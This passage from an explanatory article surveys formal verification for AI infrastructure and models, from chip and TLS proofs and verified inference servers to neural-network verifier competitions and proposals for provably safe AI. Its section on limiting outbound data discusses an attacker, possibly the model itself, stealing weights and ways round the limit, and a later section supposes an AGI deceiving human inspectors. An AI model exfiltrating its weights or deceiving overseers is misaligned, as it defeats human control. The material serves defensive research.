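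The chip forecast had the best start, with little help from AI. In February 2025, lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* announced a proof about a small 32-bit processor core created by Microsoft. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge used a commercial verification tool to show that the core performs the memory operations the official RISC-V specification requires for any stream of instructions. They proved simple properties first and used those to prove harder ones. Irving's forecast concerns an entire chip inside a major hardware company. A chip also has memory controllers, connections and other devices besides the core. Extending such a proof to a whole simple chip by the end of 2027 seems feasible, whether or not AI does most of the proving.

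That proof relies on the official specification, which is written in a language called Sail. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the general RISC-V version of that specification. Nothing suggests that the bug affected the Microsoft core. But if a chip company proved its design equivalent to a faulty specification, its chip would have the same fault. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this bug only because they tried to base a kernel's proof on the specification.

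## Efforts to verify the software that trains and runs models

When someone sends a question to a language model, the request travels encrypted over the internet to an inference server, the program that schedules requests for the model. The server runs GPU code that a compiler has translated into the chips' own instructions. If several customers share a machine, a hypervisor keeps their work separate. Engineers could prove something useful about each of these layers and the hardware underneath, but they have made much more progress on some than on others.

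### From the network to the model

Some of the strongest results are in encryption. The goal is to prove that an attacker who controls the whole network can neither read nor change a request. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists the existing proofs. Project Everest verified a reference version of TLS 1.3 (the protocol that protects most web traffic), including data encryption and much of the handshake. Verified cryptographic libraries also exist, including HACL*, which supplies code to Firefox. Nobody has yet turned these pieces into a verified TLS server with the speed and features of a commercial one.

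Even a verified protocol will admit the wrong person if somebody configures it badly. Many companies protect their internal machines with WireGuard, and researchers have proved security properties of its handshake. A separate program, the control plane, decides which devices may connect. If the control plane fails to remove a laptop that a former employee kept, WireGuard will still let the laptop connect and encrypt its traffic. ARIA thinks most of the operational risk lies in the control plane, and no widely used control plane has been proved correct.

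In 2026, Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL began Keystone, a project to build inference servers with machine-checked guarantees. They chose inference servers partly because the specification is unusually short for such a large program. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes the weights and the text so far and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *f* is that calculation, *w* the weights and *x* the user's text, the server should base its answer on *f*(*w*, *x*) and nothing else.

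Running this calculation for one user after another would be far too slow, so real servers process many requests together and let new ones join as others finish. They also keep intermediate results in small blocks of memory and reuse them when two requests begin with the same text. Each of these shortcuts could mix up two customers' data. Keystone aims to prove that the fast server still computes *f*. Such a proof would also guarantee some privacy. If Alice's answer depends only on *f*(*w*, Alice's text), Bob's text cannot leak into it.

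That proof would not cover timing. Suppose Bob sends a confidential document, and Alice then sends her guess at its opening lines. If the server reuses results it stored for Bob, Alice gets her reply sooner and learns that she guessed right. Donaldson also worries about denial of service, which a proof about *f* does not prevent, since a server that never replies gives no wrong answers.

ARIA suggests proving another theorem, that no text or command can leave the system without passing through a fixed series of checks. Existing products run such checks without proving that nothing can bypass them. ARIA describes the guarantee as structural, not semantic. The theorem would show that a filter examined every answer, but the filter might still miss a harmful one.

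### GPU code and its compilers

A GPU runs the same function in thousands of threads at once. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The result may then differ from one run to the next. GPUVerify, a tool that Donaldson and colleagues started building in 2011, tries to prove that a GPU program has no races.

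For example, suppose thread *i* reads entry *i* + 1 of a list and writes to entry *i*. Thread 4 may read entry 5 while thread 5 is writing to it. The programmer can prevent this by placing a barrier, a point that every thread must reach before any thread continues, after all the reads and before all the writes. GPUVerify must still show that no two threads write to the same entry. With 10,000 threads there are about 50 million pairs, but GPUVerify reasons about just two threads, *i* and *j*, and assumes only that *i* ≠ *j*. They write to entries *i* and *j*, which are different, so no pair writes to the same entry.

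GPUVerify could handle most programs in public benchmark collections, and it found several real races. It gave false alarms when the memory locations a thread used depended on data that other threads had written. Its constraint solvers were also unpredictable, and simplifying a program sometimes made the proof much slower. The method assumes that threads coordinate only through barriers, which was almost always true in 2011. Freedom from races is also a weak property, since a race-free program can still multiply the wrong numbers every time it runs.

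Audiences kept asking Donaldson whether they could trust the GPU compiler, and he found that they often couldn't. One of his undergraduates, Christopher Lidbury, adapted Csmith to the GPU language OpenCL and found more than 50 compiler bugs, most of them in commercial products. A later tool, GraphicsFuzz, found bugs affecting every combination of GPU and driver (the software that controls the chip) that the team tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. Customers who share a GPU in a data centre also depend on their data being kept separate.

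A proof about a GPU compiler needs a precise definition of the languages it translates, and researchers have only partial definitions. Donaldson's group worked with Google engineers on SPIR-V, a standard intermediate language for GPU compilers. Its rules about loops and branches were ambiguous, and some contradicted what the designers had intended. The group built a formal model, compared it with the written rules, the tests and the designers' judgement, and arrived at simpler rules that are now part of the standard. The analysis covered only examples up to a certain size, so it was closer to systematic testing than to proof. Also, most AI software uses Nvidia's own tools instead of SPIR-V.

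### Hypervisors and hardware

A hypervisor's most important property is that no virtual machine can read or change another's memory. seL4 has a comparable proof, but Microsoft's Hyper-V does not. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) modified KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, so that a core of a few thousand lines controlled access to memory. They proved that this core protects each virtual machine's data even if an attacker takes over the rest of the hypervisor. An AI company would need to extend such a proof to its GPUs, which have their own memory and software.

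AI agents need finer control than virtual machines provide, because an agent may legitimately need one file or tool but not another. ARIA proposes a verified runtime in which an agent holds an unforgeable token for each thing it may use. The designers would prove that the agent cannot exceed its permissions even if an attacker tricks it. seL4 already works this way at the operating-system level, but the layer for agents does not exist yet. The proof would not stop an agent from misusing a permission it was given.

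Below the hypervisor, operators rely more on trust in the manufacturer than on proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program's memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. A customer who has only a proof about a program cannot tell whether a distant data centre is running it. An attestation can confirm that, though it does not show that the program is safe. A customer with both could rely on the proved property without visiting the data centre, provided the hardware was sound.

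Few hardware designs come with a proof that they are correct. According to ARIA, most descriptions of what a processor's instructions do exist only as hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that appear when two implementations disagree. A formal description made it possible to prove properties of Microsoft's small RISC-V core, but that core is far simpler than the GPUs that run large models.

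### Certigrad and the problem of rounding

An early attempt to prove a machine-learning system correct concerned training. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built a system called Certigrad in Lean. Training adjusts the weights again and again in the direction that most reduces the model's error, and that direction comes from a quantity called the gradient. Certigrad estimates the gradient partly by random sampling, so a single estimate *g* is seldom exact. The authors proved that the estimates are right on average:

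average of *g* = ∇*L*(*w*),

where *L*(*w*) is the error with weights *w* and ∇*L*(*w*) is its true gradient. A mistake here is hard to find by testing, because a model with slightly wrong gradients may still improve, only more slowly or to a worse final result.

Certigrad trained a small network with performance comparable to training the same network in TensorFlow, Google's popular machine-learning software. But the proof treated numbers as exact, while the running program rounded them and used an unverified library for matrix arithmetic. The theorem also holds when the training data has been sabotaged.

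Rounding matters more for today's models, because GPUs often store numbers in only 16 bits to save time and memory. One common 16-bit format can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but nothing between them, and a sum of 2,049 rounds down to 2,048. Consequently

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

A GPU divides a long sum among its threads, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the server is processing. This weakens the argument about Alice and Bob. Bob's text cannot appear in Alice's answer, but his request can change the order of addition and therefore how the server rounds her scores. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, she may get a different word, and the rest of her answer may differ too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which a model was given the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different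 answers, even though it always chose the token with the highest score.

A team could instead prove that each computed score is within some distance ε of the exact one. This would guarantee that the server chooses the right token when the best score exceeds the next by more than 2ε, but not when the gap is smaller. Alternatively, engineers could fix the order of addition, so that the same request always gives the same scores. Horace He and colleagues did this, and the time for their test workload rose from 26 seconds to 42. That slowdown would be very expensive for a company that spends billions on GPUs, though further engineering might reduce it.

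### Closed drivers and changing code

Much of the software that controls GPUs is closed-source, so outsiders cannot verify it. On phones, an application's developer cannot predict which compiler will translate its graphics code, because each device's driver compiles the code when the program runs. Data centre operators have an easier task because they choose the GPUs and the driver version.

The operator could also try to ignore the compiler and verify the machine code it produces, as Anthropic did with the 123 libraries. That requires a definition of the machine's instructions. Nvidia documents an intermediate language called PTX in detail but publishes much less about the instructions its chips execute. Without the manufacturer's help, anyone verifying GPU code will therefore probably have to stop at PTX and assume that everything below it is correct.

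Inference software also changes quickly, often every week, as engineers add new models and make the code faster. A theorem about *f*(*w*, *x*) can cover every possible *w*, so a company could retrain its model without changing the proof. But a new network design changes *f* itself, so the specification must change too. A new generation of GPUs may require different code and a different hardware model. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models can repair proofs after such changes, though they would have to do so within days to keep up with weekly releases.

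### A limit on how fast data can leave

These difficulties make it attractive to verify something much smaller, such as a device that limits how fast data can leave a building. In 2024 RAND described a model's weights as the crown jewels of an AI organisation, because a thief who has them can abuse the model almost without restraint. The weights are also very large, so if all data leaving the building must pass through the device, a proof that it enforces the limit can guarantee that stealing them takes a long time.

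Suppose the device keeps a number called its credit, which starts at zero and grows by *R* every second. It lets a message of *n* bytes out only if the credit is at least *n*, and then subtracts *n* from the credit. After *t* seconds,

bytes sent + credit = *R* × *t*.

The credit plus the bytes sent always equals *R* × *t*. Both sides are zero at the start, and each second adds *R* to both. Sending a message moves *n* from the credit to the bytes sent, which leaves the sum unchanged. Since the credit never falls below zero, the bytes sent never exceed *R* × *t*.

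If outgoing data is limited to 1 megabyte per second, copying a 1-terabyte model out takes at least 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes at least 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years. This guarantee holds even if an attacker, which could be the model itself, controls every computer in the building except the one enforcing the limit. Nobody has to verify the server, the compiler or the GPU code. Anthropic announced a preliminary version of such limits, without a proof that they hold, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

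The calculation relies on several assumptions, each of which an attacker could try to break:

- **One channel.** If 100 sites hold the same model and each has its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, an intruder in all of them can take a hundredth from each in under three hours.
- **No side channels.** The device does not count information that leaves through power use or radio signals.
- **No physical theft.** An employee with a disk in a bag avoids the limit altogether.
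- **No smaller copy.** Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the time from 11.6 days to 2.9, usually with some loss of quality. And if the thief already has an encrypted backup, only the key has to leave, which may be 32 bytes long.

A tight limit also restricts legitimate use. A token is about 4 bytes of English text, so 1 megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 users who each receive 50 tokens per second. At 10 kilobytes per second, only 50 people could use the model at once, which might be enough for a government facility but is far too few for a popular chatbot. Even the looser limit only delays an intruder, so the operator still needs people who will notice the intrusion within a week or so.

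RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres is for the stricter kind of facility and aims at Security Level 5, the highest on a five-level scale. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) explains that the top two levels assume nation-state attackers. The design's one-way links suit the traffic between most zones, but something must carry answers out to users, and a proved limit on the speed of that outgoing data would fit there. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping.

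### Designs and working systems

Several efforts to verify this infrastructure have produced working systems, but each covers only part of the path a request takes. The more complete schemes are planned but not yet built.

| Work | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Cryptographic functions | Verified code in everyday use |
| GPUVerify | Races in GPU programs | Working tool, tried on public benchmarks |
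| Certigrad | Gradients for training | Working research system from 2017 |
| Verified KVM | Separation of virtual machines | Working research system from 2021 |
| Keystone | Inference servers | Project begun in 2026 |
| ARIA's output checks and agent runtime | What a model or agent can do | Suggestions for funded teams |
| RAND's data centre | A whole facility | Design |

People who set priorities for AI security seem to want more of this work, though perhaps not as their first priority. *AI Security Priorities* drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. The verification item, which they ranked ninth for importance, covers provable mechanisms against specific dangerous actions by AI systems, such as sending data out without permission. A speed limit on outgoing data would be a simple example. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module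 for storing weights ranked eighth. Formal verification was not among the top six for cost-effectiveness, where they preferred cheaper measures such as a shared library of security tools.

The agenda discloses that one of its authors co-founded Watertight AI, a company that could profit if people adopted some of the agenda's recommendations, including the one on formal verification. The ranking came from the participants, not from him, and RAND told its reviewers about the conflict of interest.

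ARIA is funding some of this work, including Keystone, through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began with a different aim. The programme's 2024 thesis proposed to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". An older project list, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, shows that ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit for the machine learning. ARIA also sought organisations to use the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

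In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* and gave two reasons for it. AI had improved faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that any capable AI agent could use to build models and proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Neither reason implies that the original goal of putting powerful AI behind mathematical guarantees was impossible, but the programme now spends its applications budget mainly on proving ordinary software and hardware secure.

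ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to the current page of its *Safeguarded AI* programme. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone, without phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers, account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. By that estimate, preventing all such attacks would still leave most of the cost.

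The programme's rules should make its results more informative than most. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove something, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the result and choose the next target. They must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for gaps a checker cannot find. The last cycle ends in November 2027, a month before the deadline for Irving's forecasts.

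## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Proving how a particular model behaves requires reasoning about its weights, because the code is simple and nearly the same for every model. A programmer can write a transformer in a few hundred lines, mostly arithmetic, and the same code can translate Finnish or play chess depending on the weights.

Writing the specification is a bigger problem. Developers usually train a network for a task because nobody can write down rules for it. A car needs a network to recognise pedestrians, for example, because there is no mathematical definition of "a photograph of a pedestrian". Specifying a chatbot's answers is even harder. "Mixing bleach and ammonia releases a toxic gas" warns most readers of a danger, but it tells a few how to make the gas. A formula for "harmless answer", which nobody has written, would therefore have to describe who is asking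 and what they will do next.

### Local robustness

Researchers can at least state that a small change to the input should make only a small change to the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual definition. A network *f* is robust around an input *a* if, for every input *x*,

‖*x* − *a*‖ ≤ ε implies ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*a*)‖ ≤ δ,

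where ‖·‖ measures distance and ε and δ are small numbers. For a network that sorts pictures into classes, the requirement is normally that the label stays the same. Accurate networks often fail this test, because changing some pixels by amounts too small to see can make them give a different label.

Testing cannot establish robustness, because even a single picture has too many slight variants to check. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number can change by at most 2 in either direction, it has five possible values, and the picture has 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, variants.

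Robustness is also a weak property, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. And a proof covers only small regions around known examples, so a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that researchers settle for these regions because there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use.

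Engineers can state stronger properties when each input has a physical meaning. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, based on five measurements such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. One property is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property describes the network's behaviour across a whole range of situations instead of a few examples.

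### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how verifiers work. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose the specification requires *y* to be at most 1.5.

The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to settle the question, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ cannot both be positive and the method ignores this when it tracks each range separately.

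Splitting the problem in two recovers the missing information:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

So *y* never exceeds 1, which is the true limit, because the inputs 1 and 0 reach it. The specification holds.

Each split fixes the sign of one quantity, and within each case the network is just linear arithmetic, which computers handle easily. But a network with *n* independent signs can have 2ⁿ cases. At a thousand cases per second, checking them all would take about 12 days for 30 signs and more than 36 million years for 60.

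### Why no method is fast on every network

A cleverer method might avoid most of those cases, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property of this kind is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

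The proof builds logic puzzles into networks. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be inputs that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and take the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*". This condition fails only if *c* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0. The neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron for each condition, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when every condition is true. A few more neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore quickly solve all such puzzles, and thousands of other problems that computer scientists have reduced to them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built this way. The organisers know the answers in advance, so they can use the benchmark to catch mistakes in the verifiers.

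The result is a bigger problem for proofs than for counterexamples. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and nobody knows a general way to keep such proofs short. Easy checking helps AI provers a great deal with software, but it is less useful if the proof is too long to write down.

But the theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs. At VNN-COMP in July 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. This was possible because most neurons keep the same sign over a small enough region of inputs and need no split.

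### Bounds first, then splits

The best verifiers split only when they have to, and they use better bounds than simple ranges. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Applied to the small network, this gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without any split. Unlike the ranges, the lines preserve how each neuron depends on the inputs. But they are not always exact. At *z* = 0 the line is at 1/2 while ReLU is 0, and such gaps accumulate in networks with many layers.

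The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, passes bounds like these through the whole network on a GPU and adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. If the bound proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose sign is undecided, creates one case for each sign, and computes tighter bounds for both. It discards every case that the bounds settle and splits the rest again. This method, called branch and bound, always gives an answer for ReLU networks given enough time.

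SuperSimple, a much simpler entry in the competition, searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds, but never splits. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. In the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It also produced results on fewer benchmarks, so splitting doesn't explain the whole difference.

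### The 2026 competition

Interest in the competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, compared with 11 teams and 24 benchmarks a year later. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in that track, or 94%. In more than a third of those, the answer was that the property was false. Its results on seven of the benchmarks vary widely:

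| Benchmark | Weights in the largest network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT (small transformers) | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | Up to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
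| TLL (artificial networks) | 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The photograph and transformer benchmarks often exclude cases that were too easy, so these results are not success rates for typical questions. They still show that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The TLL networks are large but have only two inputs. Some VGGNet16 questions let only one pixel change, which leaves most neurons' signs fixed. The transformers are tiny, but all 3,072 inputs can vary at once, and they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

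No verifier proved robustness in any case for the traffic-sign networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties. These counterexamples are useful because they show that networks meant to help cars read road signs can misclassify them.

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, well above the few million weights that Dolcetti and colleagues described as the usual limit. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, over 7,000 times as many. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark are more similar to a language model than VGGNet16, which is an image classifier, but Kimi K2 has 13 million times as many weights as the larger of them. The benchmark's designers made these transformers unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to verify them, and they label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

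### Training networks to be provable

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs and penalises the network when those bounds are too loose to prove robustness. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. The results for two of them, trained on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2 in each colour value, show that the method has a drawback.

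| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original pictures | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Proved correct on every permitted variant | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Verifier ran out of time (1,000 seconds) | 6.6% | 14.3% |

Ordinary networks label well over 95% of these pictures correctly, so making a network provable greatly reduces its accuracy. The wider network is more accurate than the standard one. Fewer of its cases were proved robust, but it may not be less robust. If every unfinished case turned out to be robust, the wider network would score 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%. The verifier was too slow to show which network is more robust, so larger networks may be harder to verify.

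The method also protects only against very small changes. When each colour value could change by up to 8, which is still hard to see, the proofs covered 35.5% of the pictures for the better of two networks.

### Whether to believe the verifier

Most neural-network verifiers report a result without a proof that a small checker could examine. When a verifier reports that a property is false, it also supplies an input that anyone can run to confirm this, but the competition does not yet require verifiers to give evidence that a property is true. Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal, and some researchers have already built verifiers that produce proofs for a separate program to check.

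Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, which includes failing to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. On the small transformers, the verifier ACT reported proving all 200 properties, whereas the overall winner proved 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but a faulty verifier that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples.

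The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers and settled only 56 fewer questions than the winner. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. AI can evidently write a competitive verifier quickly, but a good score doesn't prove that the verifier is correct. Even a correct verifier would not make proofs about a running network exact, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its calculations.

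### From pictures to sentences

Words are harder to perturb than pixels because they can't be changed by small numerical amounts. The safeNLP benchmark gets around this by verifying a small network attached to a language model. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The designers generated many rewordings of each sentence and computed the smallest box that contained all their lists. The verifier must prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

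α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, but it is not obvious what the answers mean. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A rewording that nobody thought of may also fall outside the box. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between the real problem and its numerical version the embedding gap. The proof also says nothing about Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the network it feeds.

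Work on generative language models is at an earlier stage. NeuralSAT's developers are trying to extend bounding methods to GPT-type models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes using correspondences between kinds of transformer and automata, which are simple abstract machines that mathematicians already know how to analyse. Neither approach defines what counts as a harmless answer, but both could be useful for proving narrower properties, such as that a model's output always follows a required format.

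### The 2026 review

The competition tests general-purpose verifiers, so its results might not show successes in particular industries. Newcomb and Ochoa looked for these in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review published in February 2026. They searched four digital libraries for research from 2020 to mid-2025 and selected 46 studies from 916 papers. Most of the methods resemble the ones above, and the applications include collision avoidance, driving and aircraft maintenance.

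The total is small partly because the review excluded work on cybersecurity and any article that didn't explicitly mention formal methods or formal verification. The trend is more informative, since the number of studies per year stayed roughly steady while the models companies deployed grew enormously. The review lists scaling to large models and the lack of real-world validation among the persistent problems, and treats language models as a subject for future research.

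Some studies avoid the specification problem by comparing two networks. Companies often compress a network to run it on a small device, and one team proved limits on how far the compressed network's output can differ from the original's for any input in a given region. The original network serves as the specification, so nobody has to define the right answer, but the compressed network keeps whatever faults the original had.

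### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Branch and bound does not use any knowledge of how a network solves its task. With that knowledge, researchers might be able to prove more with less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried using such knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means working out which algorithm a network's weights carry out.

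"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list, and proves a minimum accuracy over all possible lists. The simplest proof runs the network on every list, which for four numbers between 0 and 63 means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. But these networks pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output. A shorter proof can therefore check that each number gets more attention than every smaller one, which involves only about 2,000 pairs, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. It must also allow for the weights' other, less regular effects.

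The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. The untidy effects were the main obstacle, because a short proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction at once. These assumptions compound from one step to the next until the guarantee is nearly worthless.

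*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof took about a third as long as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained. Such a proof is a good test of whether an explanation of a network is right, because a wrong explanation gives a poor guarantee. But the method is still far from verifying large models. The task has only 14,400 inputs, while there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 words, and a proof that took a third as long as trying them all would still take far too long.

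### Formal methods as a foundation

Singh and Chawla go further in *Position*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that formal methods are the principled foundation of safe AI, because they justify more trust than intuition, bug finding or benchmarks can. They propose using formal methods to prove that trained models have the desired safety properties, to guide training towards those properties, and to explain reliably how models work. Singh helped to develop some of the bounding methods that current verifiers use, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in it.

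All three uses exist on a small scale. Researchers have proved safety properties of networks that advise aircraft, certified training produces networks that are easier to verify, and the work on list-picking transformers turns explanations into theorems. For a controller with a few inputs that engineers understand, it is reasonable to call this a foundation. For language models, the claim is a hope about future research, and Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates claim too much applies. The best general-purpose verifier left more than a third of the questions in a 76,000-weight transformer benchmark unanswered, and faster computers would not help specify which property a chatbot should have.

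Larger proofs may still be possible despite these numbers. Verifiers have improved, and AI systems can now help write proofs. A developer could also give up some ability to get a model that people can understand and verify. But on CIFAR-10, designing a model for verification already lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points, even though the property verified is much weaker than safety. A company whose competitors sell unverified models would find such a loss hard to accept.

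Formal methods can do more today if the theorem is about what surrounds the network. In one study in Newcomb and Ochoa's review, researchers placed a shield between a learning agent and the system it controlled. The shield lets through only actions that meet certain conditions, and the researchers proved in the proof assistant KeYmaera X that such actions keep the system safe. Their theorem holds whatever the network has learned, so the agent can keep learning without a new proof. The proof relies, however, on a mathematical model of how the system responds to each action.

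## Whether proofs can cover an AI system's effects on the world

That shield guards one agent controlling one system that engineers can describe with equations. Some researchers want similar protection to cover everything a powerful AI system could do. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

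In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, hardware would not act until it had checked a proof that the action met a written specification. They give the example of a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the plan, the design program would have to prove that its design was safe for humans, data centres would run only certified programs, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proof because even an AGI that could deceive a human inspector could not make a sound checker accept a proof of a false theorem. They expect the programs that pass these checks will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached.

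The claim that there is only one path is less bold than it sounds, because if a guarantee means a proof, only a proof can supply one. The harder questions are whether anyone can produce such proofs about the physical world and whether weaker assurance would be enough.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three components that such a proof would need. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of each action the AI might take. A verifier then produces evidence, which outsiders can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, the Stanford professor who now runs a verification start-up.

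The world model is the main addition to ordinary software verification. A proof about a compiler relates the program's inputs to its outputs, but harm usually depends on what the outputs cause. The instruction "turn left" is harmless on an empty road but deadly beside a cliff. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where it cannot be exact.

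"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" accepts several kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system never violates the specification, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation also qualifies. A "guaranteed safe" system may therefore have a small, known risk of causing harm.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses some orders

A DNA synthesiser builds strands to order from four chemical bases. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two very different theorems about such a machine.

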